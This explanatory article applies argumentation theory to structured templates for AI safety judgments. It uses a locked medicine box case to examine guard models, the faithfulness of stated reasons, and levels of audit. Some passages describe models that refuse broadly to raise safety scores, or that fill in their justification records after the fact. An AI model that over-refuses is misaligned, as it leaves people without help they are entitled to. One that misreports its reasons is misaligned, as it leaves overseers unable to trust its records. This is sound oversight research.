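# Structured argument templates for AI safety judgments

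## What is a structured argument template, and what is an audit of a safety judgment?

A structured argument template is a fixed set of fields that an AI model must fill in when it makes a safety judgment. A safety judgment is a decision to answer, refuse, flag, allow or block something based on its possible harm. The fields typically hold the premises of the decision, an assessment of harm, answers to some standard objections, and the verdict. The form comes from argumentation theory, the study of how people support and attack conclusions in conversation, law and science. Researchers have begun to apply it to AI models because they want to inspect individual decisions, which is hard to do when a model returns only the word "refuse".

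### Who makes a safety judgment

The assistant often makes the safety judgment itself by choosing to help, decline, or help with part of the request. Developers also commonly add a guard model, a separate model that labels requests or responses as harmful or harmless. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) points out that a guard model may block a request that the assistant would have answered safely, or allow one that the assistant then answers badly.

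An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools as well as writing replies, faces the same kind of decision whenever it is about to do something with lasting effects. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes that an agent must write a record that includes a verdict before it makes any lasting change, such as storing a memory or going ahead with a plan.

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines such externalized reasoning as explicit, inspectable intermediate steps toward a final answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes how developers use reinforcement learning to train some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to produce a thinking phase and then an answer phase. A justification, by contrast, consists of the reasons the model gives the reader for its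 verdict. An argument template may appear in the trace, the justification, or a log that the user never sees. For example, the assistant that Jampani and colleagues trained writes a short safety plan before each answer, and the surrounding software removes the plan from the reply and stores it for developers.

### The locked medicine box

A woman asks an AI assistant how to open the locked box that holds her father's medicines. She writes that he has dementia and has lost the key. The assistant has no information except her message.

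If her story is true, her father may miss a dose while she waits. But the story could be false, and the writer may be after someone else's painkillers or may be the person the lock is meant to protect. Even a true story doesn't explain why the box has a lock, and families sometimes lock up medicines so that a confused person does not take them twice.

Suppose the assistant replies: "I'm sorry you're dealing with this. I can't explain how to open a locked medicine box, because that could be dangerous, but his pharmacist may be able to help." A reviewer can check that this free-form answer refuses, is polite, and makes a sensible referral. The answer also gives a reason of sorts, but the reviewer cannot tell from it who is in danger, how likely the danger is, or whether the model gave any weight to the missed dose. The reviewer also cannot tell whether the stated reason had anything to do with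 the refusal.

Now suppose a guard model reads the same message and returns the word "unsafe". The reviewer can compare this verdict with their own opinion and, with enough messages, work out an error rate, but they cannot find the mistake behind any one error. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, describe the same problem in the labels that developers use to train models. Running the judging model again may reproduce its verdict, but it does not show which intermediate decision led to that verdict, such as whether the model interpreted the message as a request for step-by-step instructions.

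Some guard models give slightly more information. The prompt in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tells the model to end with a label and the exact words from the message that it counts as unsafe. For the medicine box, those words might be "open the locked box". A reviewer then knows which phrase triggered the label, but not why opening this box would hurt anyone. When the label is "safe", the prompt requires the explanation "safe prompt", so the final output doesn't help a reviewer investigate a harmful message that got through.

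### The parts of an argument

A premise is a statement that an arguer relies on to support a conclusion. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought that the division into premises and conclusion was too coarse, because it groups together statements that people challenge in different ways. A challenger may first ask "What have you got to go on?", and the arguer answers with a fact. If the challenger then asks "How do you get there?", the arguer needs a general rule that permits the step from the fact to the claim, rather than another fact. Toulmin called this rule the warrant.

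His example concerns a man named Harry, who was born in Bermuda when it was a British colony. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, works through all six roles that the argument contains:

| Role | What it does | In the argument about Harry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | Harry is a British subject |
| Grounds (Toulmin's "data") | Give the facts behind the claim | Harry was born in Bermuda |
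| Warrant | Permits the step from grounds to claim | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject |
| Backing | Shows why the warrant holds | The statutes on nationality |
| Qualifier | Marks how strong the claim is | "Presumably" |
| Rebuttal | Names the exceptions | His parents were aliens, or he has become a naturalised American |

Keeping these roles apart makes disagreement specific. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, illustrate this with a city debating protected bike lanes. A critic can accept the figures on cyclist injuries and still object that a lane on one street would delay ambulances. That objection is a rebuttal, and it leaves the rest of the argument intact. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) makes a similar point about legal explanations, where a reader can test each argument's premise, warrant and backing.

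Warrants often go unstated. A model that helps the daughter may rely on a rule such as "people who give a caring reason for opening a lock usually have one", and a reviewer might accept everything she wrote but doubt that rule. A warrant's backing determines how a reviewer should check it. Verheij explains that Toulmin saw that the warrant about Bermudans rests on statutes, while the warrant that a whale is a mammal rests on a system of classification. In a safety judgment, a warrant might rest on a developer's written policy or on evidence about who sends such messages. A reviewer would check the first by reading the policy and the second by looking at data.

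The argument about Harry is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. If Harry turns out to have become an American, the conclusion no longer holds, even though he was born in Bermuda and the warrant is still a good general rule. New information can't overturn a deductive argument in this way. Someone who accepts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man must accept that Socrates is mortal, whatever else they learn about him, unless they take back one of the premises.

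Safety judgments about strangers' messages are nearly always defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them. The daughter's account supports helping her, but that support would be much weaker if she added that a nurse locked the box after her father took a double dose. In Toulmin's example, Harry's birth in Bermuda creates the presumption that he is British, while the fact that his parents were not aliens only protects that presumption against one exception. Similarly, the lack of any warning sign in the daughter's message removes a reason against helping her but is not itself a reason to help.

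An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of everyday argument in which typical premises support a conclusion without proving it. *Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) collects sixty-five of them. One is the argument from expert opinion, in which an expert's statement about their own field counts as a reason to believe it.

A critical question is a standard objection attached to a scheme, such as whether the expert's field covers the matter. An arguer who cannot answer it loses the scheme's support. Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, hold that an argument needs a good answer to every critical question to succeed, but that it can still fail when all of them are answered, because the questions cover only the common ways such an argument fails.

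### Reliability, faithfulness and auditability

An argument template might improve a model's decisions, tie those decisions to reasons, or help a person check them. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others.

Reliability is how often safety judgments are right, counting both harmful help and needless refusal as errors. If needless refusal didn't count, a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. Jampani and colleagues warn that a model trained only on its final answers can similarly improve its safety scores by refusing broadly, without recognising the threat in the requests that deserved refusal.

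Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons produced the verdict. One way to test it is to change a single factor in the input and see whether the answer changes. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a factor's influence as the probability that the answer changes when the tester replaces that factor with an alternative. In the paper's invented example, a model is asked which of two candidates is more likely to get a job that requires punctuality, and it picks the one who arrived on time. It rates the other candidate's lateness as a strong influence, 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the true influence is zero. The answer does flip when the tester removes the punctuality requirement from the job description.

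A plausible account of a decision is therefore weak evidence of what caused it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which is about models that explain human choices, adds that a trace can help predict a decision without explaining it.

Auditability is how well a reviewer can use the record to check a judgment and find and correct any errors. Jampani and colleagues want developers to be able to tell whether a failure came from misreading the threat, choosing the wrong action, or giving an answer that departed from the model's own plan. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes auditability, which is whether an observer can efficiently check each step of an explanation, from faithfulness, which is whether the explanation is causally connected to the answer.

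Each property can occur alone. In the examples that follow, the daughter is telling the truth and helping her is the right decision.

A guard model can be reliable without explaining its verdicts. For example, a model labels nearly every message about locks and medicines correctly, and separate software adds the same sentence to each label: "This decision follows our safety policy." The sentence played no part in any verdict, so a reviewer who finds one of the rare errors can't use it to work out what went wrong.

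Reasoning can be faithful without being correct or easy to review. A model writes forty pages of fragments and false starts about the daughter's message. Somewhere in the middle it notes that the box "could be anyone's", and this stated reason does cause it to refuse. But the refusal is wrong, and few reviewers would ever find the note.

A refusal can be auditable even when it is wrong and the record did not cause it. For example, a model might refuse every message that contains the word "locked" and fill in its record afterwards. According to one such record, the writer cares for her father, he needs his tablets tonight, nothing suggests that opening the locked box would endanger him, and carers should get help unless there is a sign of danger. The verdict field contains "refuse". A reviewer can see within a minute that the verdict contradicts the reasons, and can overturn it.

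Chang and Chang say that such a record does not make the underlying model more correct. They compare it to a flight recorder, which does not fly the aircraft but is needed to analyse an accident afterwards.

### Three levels of audit

The word "audit" covers checks that vary widely in strength. The weakest tests only whether a person can read and follow the record. *The Distillation Game* (2026) has a 1-to-5 rubric for this, which a judging model and human raters both applied to reasoning traces on mathematics problems. A trace dominated by garbled text or repeated fragments gets a 1. Length does not affect the score as long as a reader can verify each step without guessing. A record can score well on this check and still support the wrong verdict or none.

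A stronger check tests whether the verdict follows from the record. This would catch the model that listed reasons to help and then refused, but it would not catch a false entry in the record. For example, Lyu and Rahmani have a language model record ten attributes of a request and a response, including the topic and whether the user wants a specific method. Fixed rules then turn these attributes into a verdict on the response. One rule counts a refusal as justified when the topic is sensitive and the user asks for a method. Refusing the daughter's message is therefore justified if the model files the message under "illegal activity", but another rule makes the same refusal unjustified if the model files it under "benign".

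Both verdicts follow from their records, so only a separate check of the topic can settle which record is right. Some entries can't be checked this way. For example, a reviewer can confirm from the log that the daughter wrote that her father has dementia, but not whether he has it.

The most demanding check tests whether the verdict changes when someone corrects the record. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) explains that this check is needed even when the verdict already follows from the record, because the model may have reached its verdict by a shortcut from the input that happens to agree with what it wrote down. To put the paper's definition in symbols, let *m* be the record, *y* the model's verdict, and *C(m)* the verdict that the record implies. The verdict follows from the record if *y = C(m)*. The tester then edits the record to *m\** and has the model decide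 again, giving *y\**. The model passes the stricter check if *y\* = C(m\*)* as well.

In the medicine box example, a record might say that the box belongs to a stranger, and the model's refusal would follow from that record. Suppose a reviewer corrects the owner to "the user's father" and runs the judgment again. If the model still refuses, and nothing else in the record supports refusal, the reviewer has corrected the record without changing the decision. The twelve models that Somov and colleagues tested often failed in this way.

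This check requires a function *C* that determines what the corrected record implies. Somov and colleagues chose tasks that have one, such as grading a chemistry answer by adding up the points on a checklist. Defeasible arguments do not come with such a function. If the reviewer changes "he needs a dose tonight" to "he needs a dose tomorrow", two careful people may disagree about whether the verdict should change, and then neither can tell whether the model has failed. A designer can remove the doubt by writing rules that derive the verdict from the fields, but the rules will leave some cases undecided. Lyu and Rahmani wrote eight such rules, and their system abstains when none applies.

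## Which argument forms fit a safety decision?

A safety judgment is a decision about what to do, so the argument schemes that suit it are those people use to argue about actions. An arguer can support an action by citing a goal it serves or the value behind that goal, and can oppose it by citing bad consequences. Either side may also appeal to a rule, and the other may reply that the case is an exception.

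### Goals and values

Argumentation theorists call an argument from a goal to an action "practical reasoning". In *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, the philosopher Douglas Walton gives it two premises, that the arguer has a goal and that a certain action is a means to it. The conclusion is that the arguer ought, practically speaking, to take the action. In the medicine box case, the goal is for the father to get tonight's dose, and explaining how to open the box is a means to it.

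Someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, discuss a traveller who has to be in London at 4.15 and decides to catch the 2.30 train because it arrives in time. There may be another way to get there, or something better to do that afternoon, and the journey may have side effects bad enough to call it off. Walton's five critical questions look for gaps of this kind:

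1. Which other goals might conflict with this one?
2. Which other actions would also achieve the goal?
3. Which of the possible actions is the most efficient?
4. Is the action practically possible?
5. What other consequences would the action have?

Atkinson and colleagues also think the word "goal" can refer to different things. Suppose a man in Liverpool wants to say farewell to a friend in London who is about to leave for Australia. He can justify catching the 1.30 train by saying that he wants to be in London by 4.30, that he wants to see his friend, or that friendship requires a farewell. Each justification leaves him different alternatives. If he only has to be in London, he could drive there. If he has to see his friend, he could go to Heathrow Airport instead, and if friendship is what matters, a telephone call might do.

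Their own scheme, value-based practical reasoning, therefore has more parts. In the present circumstances, the arguer should take an action to bring about new circumstances, which will achieve a goal, which will promote a value. Sixteen critical questions go with it:

| What the questions challenge | The questions |
|---|---|
| The facts (four questions) | Are the supposed circumstances possible? Are they real? Would the action have the stated effects? Would it achieve the goal? |
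| The goal and the value (four) | Is the new situation possible? Is the part of it that makes up the goal possible? Does the goal promote the value? Is the value a legitimate one? |
| Alternatives (three) | Is there another way to get the same effects, achieve the same goal, or promote the same value? |
| Side effects (two) | Would the action damage the value it should promote? Would it damage another value? |
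| Other opportunities (two) | Would the action promote some other value? Would it rule out another action that promotes some other value? |
| Feasibility (one) | Is the action possible? |

In the medicine box case, the value behind the goal is the father's health. If a pharmacist told the daughter that this dose could wait until morning, nobody would need to open the box tonight to protect his health. Walton's shorter list could miss that option, because waiting does not achieve the goal of getting him tonight's dose.

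Values also explain why people can disagree even when they have the same facts. Atkinson and colleagues hold that rational people with complete information would have to share the same beliefs but could still choose different goals. Two reviewers might agree on how likely an overdose is and how much a missed dose matters, yet reach opposite verdicts because one gives more weight to prompt care and the other to protection. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent each such reviewer as an audience with its own ranking of values. An attack on an argument fails for any audience that ranks the value behind the argument above the value behind the attack.

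### Consequences, rules and exceptions

The argument from negative consequences has one premise, that an action would plausibly have bad consequences, and concludes that nobody should take it. Walton's example is a doctor who advises a patient to eat less salt because too much raises blood pressure. A critic can ask how likely the consequences are, what evidence supports them, and whether the action would also have good ones. For the medicine box, the argument is that instructions might help someone take medicines the lock is meant to protect.

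Arguments from rules need a premise about exceptions. In a 2003 paper on legal argument, Verheij gives a scheme for concluding Q from three premises: as a rule, if P then Q; P is the case; and there is no exception to the rule. Gordon, in *Constructing Arguments with a Computational Model of an Argumentation Scheme*, similarly treats legal rules as policies for reasoning, so that applying a rule means making an argument that someone can challenge.

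*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) gives two critical questions for arguments that apply a rule. A critic can ask whether the rule is valid and whether a higher-priority rule excludes it. In the paper's example, one rule bans vehicles from a park, but another exempts ambulances on duty.

The argument from an exceptional case is the counterpart of the argument from a rule. It starts from the premise that the case falls under an exception and concludes that the rule does not settle the case. Gordon and colleagues build it with the same rule scheme, so the same critical questions apply. The rule that creates the exception might itself be invalid, or a further rule might exclude it. A successful exception only removes the support that the rule gave, so the ambulance driver still needs a reason to drive through the park.

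### The template and the medicine box

These schemes supply most of the fields for a safety template. The template lists given facts separately from assumed ones because a reviewer can check the given facts against the log. It also has a field for the rule that applies. The fields for likelihood and evidence come from Walton's questions about negative consequences. His scheme uses the single word "bad" to cover who could be harmed, how severely, and whether anyone could undo the harm, so the template gives each of these its own field.

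Another field records what the answer adds to freely available information. It corresponds to Atkinson and colleagues' question about whether the action would have its stated effects, since a harm that would happen anyway is not an effect of the answer. The benefit field records the goal and the value behind it. The last field records what would change the verdict, because the whole argument is defeasible.

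A designer could also turn every critical question into a premise instead of listing the questions separately. Walton and Reed (2002), in *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions*, try this with the argument from expert opinion and find that either version works. They prefer to keep the questions separate because a list helps people who struggle to think of what to ask an expert.

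The table below shows the template filled in for the daughter's message, once for helping and once for refusing. The rule is an invented example of what a developer might write.

| Field | Record for helping | Record for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Facts given | The writer says that her father has dementia, that his medicines are in a locked box, and that the key is lost | Same |
| Facts assumed | **The writer may open the box** | None; **"the writer may open the box"** needs evidence |
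| Rule that applies | Explain how to open a medicine box only to someone who may open it | Same |
| Who could be harmed | Her father or another person whom the lock protects; also her father if he misses a dose | Same |
| Likelihood of harm from answering | Low, given that the writer may open the box | Unknown, because the writer may be someone the lock should keep out |
| Severity | Possibly grave, but the message does not name the medicines | Same |
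| Reversibility | Some overdoses do permanent damage, and the assistant cannot take its instructions back | Same |
| What the answer adds | Mostly speed, since she could search for general advice on small locks or call a locksmith | Same |
| Benefit | Her father may get his dose tonight, which protects his health | Same |
| Critical question: is there another way to get him the dose? | A pharmacist may be able to help. Evidence: none about tonight | Same |
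| Critical question: is the lock there to keep the writer out? | Nothing suggests it. Evidence: the message has no such sign | Same |
| Critical question: what shows that the writer may open the box? | Her account suggests it. Evidence: the message | Nothing that counts. Evidence: only her own account |
| Verdict | Help | Refuse, and suggest the pharmacist |
| What would change the verdict | A sign that the lock is there to keep her out | Independent evidence that she may open the box |

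The two records differ on one premise, "the writer may open the box", and their different likelihood entries and verdicts follow from it. Both contain the same amount of information about the daughter, but they differ on what the assistant should do when the message leaves the matter open. A reviewer who wants to overturn either verdict can go straight to that premise.

The rule depends only on whether the writer may open the box, so the harm fields matter indirectly here, by affecting whether the assistant should give her the benefit of the doubt. A reviewer in favour can argue that the answer adds little and that a missed dose could matter, while a reviewer against can cite the possible overdose. The template has no field for how the model ranks these values, so a designer who expects reviewers to disagree about them might add one.

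### Who must answer which question

Argumentation theorists would describe the daughter's case as a dispute about the burden of proof, the duty to support a statement or lose the point. Who bears this burden depends on the critical question. Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, give the example of a medical examiner who testifies that tissue from a crime scene matches the suspect's DNA. If the defence asks whether the examiner is an expert in the right field, the argument fails until the prosecution answers, because anyone who cites an expert assumes the expert is qualified in that field. But the defence has to produce evidence if it claims that the examiner is biased or dishonest, or that other experts disagree.

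Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, argue that a critic can ask any of the critical questions about practical reasoning in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, "Is there another way to get him his dose?" invites the arguer to think again, and replying that no other way comes to mind is enough to restore the argument. In the strong sense, the critic is claiming that another way exists and has to name it, such as a pharmacy that is open tonight. Walton and Godden also argue that the critic must show that an answer is unsatisfactory.

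Gordon and colleagues' account works less well when a model fills in a template alone. They note that a single agent can argue both sides in turn. But a model that writes "none that I can think of" in answer to the weak question has met its burden without looking for anything, and nobody can point out an answer it missed, such as the pharmacy, until a reviewer reads the record. Requiring evidence beside each answer partly fixes this, since the reviewer can then see that the model had no basis for its "none".

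A designer also has to decide how much evidence it takes to overturn a presumption. Walton and Gordon describe a man who sues the owner of an apartment building after falling on its dark stairway. The owner says she mailed him a letter warning that the lights were broken, and the law presumes that a properly mailed letter arrives. He replies that he checks his mail every day and never received it. Under the "bursting bubble" theory, any evidence against a presumption can defeat it, so his testimony could be enough. Under a rival theory, he must show that the letter more likely than not failed to arrive. Walton and Gordon don't choose between the theories, and they suggest that presumptions may differ in strength.

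If the daughter adds that her brother usually keeps the key, the assistant could no longer presume under the bursting bubble theory that she may open the box. It still could under the rival theory, because families often leave a key with one person for convenience, so the brother's role does not make it more likely than not that she must keep out. The entry "a sign that the lock is there to keep her out" is too vague to settle this, so the template should state how strong the sign must be.

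### How Carneades assigns the burden

Carneades, the formal model by Gordon and colleagues, assigns the burden separately for each premise. An argument in the model consists of a conclusion, a direction (for or against the conclusion) and a set of premises. Each premise belongs to one of three types:

| Type of premise | Before anyone questions it | After someone questions it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The arguer must support it | The arguer must support it |
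| Assumption | The arguer can rely on it | The arguer must support it |
| Exception | It blocks the argument only if the other side supports it | It blocks the argument only if the other side supports it |

When a decision-maker accepts or rejects a statement, that determines whether a premise based on it holds. An argument is defensible when all its premises hold. An exception counts as a premise that holds when nobody has established the exceptional circumstance. A statement is acceptable when the defensible arguments for and against it meet a chosen standard of proof.

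The difference between ordinary premises and assumptions matters when an opponent stays silent. Verheij considers a critical question redundant if it only asks whether a premise is true, since every argument needs true premises. Gordon and colleagues reply that an arguer still has to know whether silence counts as agreement. In Dutch civil law, for example, a plaintiff who claims that an offer and its acceptance created a contract must first provide evidence of both. If the defendant does not respond to that evidence, the court must accept the claim.

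Their longer example is a murder trial in California. The prosecution must support two ordinary premises, that the defendant killed the victim and did so with malice. It can assume that the murder statute is valid. Self-defence is an exception, so the defence has to raise it. A defence witness says that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and the murder charge is then no longer acceptable. The prosecution responds with a witness who says that the defendant had time to run away.

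If the two witnesses are equally strong, the outcome depends on who has to persuade the court. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must persuade the jury that the defendant did not act in self-defence, so the defence succeeds. In a civil case over the same killing, the defendant would have to persuade the court that it was self-defence, and would fail.

The medicine box records have the same structure. In both, the rule's validity is an assumption, and "the lock is there to keep the writer out" is an exception that needs some sign in the message. "The writer may open the box" is an assumption in the record for helping and an ordinary premise in the record for refusing. A reviewer who thinks the assistant should have refused can therefore ask for only that statement to be changed from an assumption to an ordinary premise.

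That change alone might not produce a refusal. Gordon and colleagues define three standards of proof, and a statement with one defensible argument for it and none against it meets all three. If the daughter's account counts as an argument that she may open the box, the premise holds even as an ordinary premise. A refusal also requires deciding that a writer's own word does not count. In Carneades, whoever designs the schemes must make that decision, and the methods for weighing arguments against each other with numbers or graphs do not settle it either.

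Gordon and colleagues suggest that the burden of proof should fall on the side with better access to the evidence. They treat an expert's unreliability as an exception because a critic can find one instance of unreliable behaviour more easily than the arguer can prove there were none. By the same principle, the daughter should have to show that she may open the box, because she knows who looks after the key. But if the assistant cannot check anything she writes and her word does not count, she cannot meet the burden, and the rule becomes a ban that also covers every honest carer. A ban may be reasonable where one wrong answer could kill many people, but it is harder to defend when most people who ask need the help and could find the information elsewhere.

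Carneades was designed for persuasion, in which one party makes a claim and another tests it. Its designers leave open whether it suits deliberation, in which people start with a problem and look for the best action. Walton doubts that deliberation has a comparable burden of proof, although he adds that nobody had studied the matter. An assistant choosing how to answer the daughter is closer to deliberating. Carneades fits the later stage better, when the assistant has given a verdict and a reviewer tests it.

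### Can a list of critical questions be complete?

The list of critical questions for practical reasoning varies by analyst. Walton gave four in 1996 and five in his later paper, and Atkinson and colleagues split up his original four and added new ones to reach sixteen. All of these lists may miss an important objection. For example, no critical question in the medicine box records covers whether the father wants his daughter to open the box.

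Atkinson and colleagues raise a similar problem with software agents that choose from a fixed library of plans. The designer decides in advance what the agent can consider, but unforeseen alternatives and consequences may arise at any time. Exceptions to rules present the same difficulty. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* develops a logical framework that supports the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that a legal rule can bind people even though nobody can state all its exceptions. An incomplete list of exceptions is therefore no reason to abandon a rule, but a model that follows the rule still needs a way to detect exceptions that nobody wrote down.

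To catch what critical questions miss, Walton and Godden cite three tests for any argument: whether its premises are acceptable, whether they support the conclusion strongly enough, and whether anything else counts against it. A designer can add the last test to the template as an open question, such as "What else counts against this verdict?" The model could then record the father's wishes, but only if it identified them as a consideration.

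Even with a good list of questions, it is hard to know when to stop. Walton and Reed point out that each answer can prompt more specific questions. Someone who asks whether an expert is trustworthy can go on to ask whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious, and the process might never end. If the arguer can never close the discussion, it is unclear how the argument could oblige anyone to accept its conclusion.

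Walton and Godden say that questioning stops when one side cannot meet its burden of proof. If the arguer has no satisfactory answer, the argument has failed. If the arguer has given an answer and the critic cannot show what is wrong with it, the critic has to stop. They add that a defeasible argument can be closed only relative to a particular body of information, never for good.

That reply suits a safety judgment fairly well, because the model has to decide with the information it has. It can answer the questions that the message gives it enough information to answer, and record the remaining doubts as assumptions or as conditions that would change the verdict. If the daughter writes again an hour later with new information, the model has to reopen the argument. The reply doesn't settle how many questions are worth asking when each one takes time, so a designer has to set that limit according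 to what is at stake.

### What if two schemes fit?

Practical reasoning and the argument from negative consequences both fit the case, but the first supports helping the daughter and the second supports refusing her. Walton groups these schemes with the value-based ones and leaves the exact relations between them to future research.

The schemes lead into one another. The last critical question for practical reasoning is about consequences, which brings in the risk of an overdose. The last question for argument from negative consequences is about good consequences, which brings in the father's dose. A thorough arguer would therefore consider the same facts from either starting point.

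The starting point still affects which decision stands if nobody objects. If the model starts with practical reasoning, the default is to help unless a critic shows that the harm is serious. If it starts with negative consequences, the default is to refuse unless someone shows that the benefit outweighs the harm. A model that chooses its own scheme can therefore shift the burden of proof without appearing to take a position.

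Hernández (2023), in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes*, argues that tying critical questions to schemes has been a mistake. A template with fixed fields partly separates them, because the model must answer the same questions whichever scheme it would have picked. The designer then has to state the presumption openly, as with the word "only" in the medicine box rule. When the two arguments rest on different values, a ranking of values like Atkinson and Bench-Capon's can decide between them for a given audience, but this doesn't show that the developer's ranking should prevail over the daughter's.

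### Good reasoning or common reasoning?

Walton's schemes describe arguments that people often make. People often argue badly, so a common pattern might not be a good standard. In *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, Lumer (2022) objects to deriving standards by abstracting patterns from groups of similar arguments. He tests the approach against several conditions, including whether it helps people reach justified opinions and communicate them.

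The form of an argument from consequences establishes little by itself, because the same form can support opposite conclusions. In an example Walton takes from Aristotle, education makes people wise, which is good, but also makes others envy them, which is bad. One speaker can use these consequences to argue that people should seek education, and another to argue that they should avoid it. Almost any answer an assistant gives could have some bad consequence, so a model that only had to fit this form could justify refusing nearly everything.

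Walton relies on the critical questions to prevent this. The argument against education, for example, becomes weak once someone asks about education's good consequences. Godden and Walton also defend schemes as standards for good argument, not only as descriptions of common ones. On that view, whether an argument is good depends on how well the critical questions are answered, but the scheme sets no threshold for how probable a harm must be or how much evidence is enough.

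Becker, in *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, takes a middle position, calling the approach easy to teach and very useful in practice but not fully satisfactory as theory. A template designer can accept that assessment. The fields for likelihood, evidence and benefit make a model write down claims that a reviewer can dispute, which is useful even if Lumer is right about the schemes they come from. But the designer should not let a model treat a completed template as proof that its verdict is justified.

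## Do critical questions improve a model's reasoning?

A designer can put critical questions into a model's prompt and require the model to answer each one before it replies. Designers hope the questions will expose bad steps in the model's reasoning, as a human critic would. Researchers have tried this mainly on mathematics and logic problems, where answers are easier to mark than safety judgments.

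### Critical-Questions-of-Thought

Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, turned critical questions into a procedure with four steps:

1. The model drafts a plan for answering the user. It must divide its reasoning into premises and conclusions, and it must not answer yet.
2. The same model checks the plan against eight yes-or-no questions.
3. A script or a person counts the positive answers. With seven or more, the plan passes. Otherwise the model starts again with a new plan. After five failed rounds the pass mark drops to five, and after ten the latest plan goes through whatever its score.
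4. The model writes its answer, with an instruction to follow the plan strictly.

The eight questions cover the roles in Toulmin's model. Two questions about the data check whether the premises are clear and whether evidence or accepted facts support them. Two about the warrant check whether logical connections lead from the premises to the conclusion and whether those connections are valid. The other four check whether there are fallacies, whether the conclusion follows, whether the reasoning fits established knowledge, and whether the conclusion is plausible.

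These questions are much more general than Walton's. They apply to any argument, so the model does not have to identify which scheme it is using, but they leave out most of what matters in a safety judgment. A plan to help the daughter open the medicine box could pass all eight questions without addressing who might be harmed or whether a pharmacist could help instead.

The pass mark is also lenient by Godden and Walton's standard, since a plan can pass even when the model has judged its logic invalid. The procedure never abstains, because the tenth plan always goes through. That is reasonable for a maths problem, but a safety designer might prefer to send a case to a person when no plan passes.

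### How large was the gain?

Castagna and colleagues tried the procedure on five models from 2024, using 40 questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended test questions. Half were reasoning problems and half were mathematics. They compared it with a plain prompt and with a prompt that told the model to think step by step. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 10, and with the plain prompt the models averaged between 6.75 and 9.5. The table shows how many points critical questions added to the average score, compared with each of the other prompts:

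| Model | Reasoning: gain over plain | Reasoning: gain over step by step | Maths: gain over plain | Maths: gain over step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.35 | +0.40 | +0.55 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.15 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.45 | +0.65 | +0.90 | +0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.35 | +0.90 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Nemotron 51B | +0.55 | −0.40 | +0.40 | +0.60 |

Scores were higher with critical questions in 18 of the 20 comparisons, equal in one and lower in one. Castagna and colleagues report an overall improvement of about 5%, which is a relative rise in the judge's score, not in the number of correct answers. The average gain over the plain prompt was 0.37 points on reasoning and 0.51 on maths. Each figure in the table compares averages over only 20 answers, so a single answer that rose from 2 to 10 would raise the average by 0.4.

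The scoring adds some doubt. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a score repeatedly until it had given the same one three times. They also prompted it again when it marked an answer down for being long or misread the reference answer. These corrections are sensible, but they depended on the researchers noticing each problem, which could have introduced unintended bias.

### Could extra computation explain it?

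Castagna and colleagues also ran Llama and Nemotron on steps 1 and 4 alone, with a plan but no questions. This raised all four scores above those from the plain prompt, and the full procedure raised them further. Across the four scores, planning alone accounts for 0.9 of the 1.9 points gained.

The other half of the gain came when the questions were added, but adding them also introduced retries. A query that goes through ten rounds takes 21 calls to the model, two for each round and one for the answer, while a plain prompt takes one. A fair comparison would use the same number of calls without the questions, for example through majority voting. *Foundation of Intelligence* (2025), a survey of research on maths word problems, describes this method as generating several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer.

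Extra attempts can improve a model's accuracy even without critical questions. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's accuracy on altered school maths problems from 43.9% with one attempt to 45.6% with a vote over eight attempts and 47.0% with a vote over sixteen. None of the changes they tried to the model's training rewards helped as much.

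Castagna and colleagues did not run such a comparison, so their results cannot show that critical questions are a better use of computation than voting. They present the method as a way to give models more time to think. They also report that the method never produced a correct answer of a kind the plain model would never give. It made the model more likely to settle on a correct answer it could already give, which voting also does.

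Nobody seems to have published a replication since. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) still listed testing whether critical questions help as intermediate steps in complex reasoning as future work. The result may also be out of date. The step-by-step prompt lowered the reasoning scores of four of the five models in the table, so even a well-known technique did not reliably help the models of 2024. A new test would have to show that critical questions add something to the reasoning traces that many models now write anyway.

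### Can models recognise argument schemes?

To use a template with scheme-specific questions, someone must first identify the argument's scheme. If the model does this and chooses the wrong scheme, it will get the wrong questions. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025) gave seven models 686 arguments people had written in online debates and asked which of seven schemes each argument used. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels.

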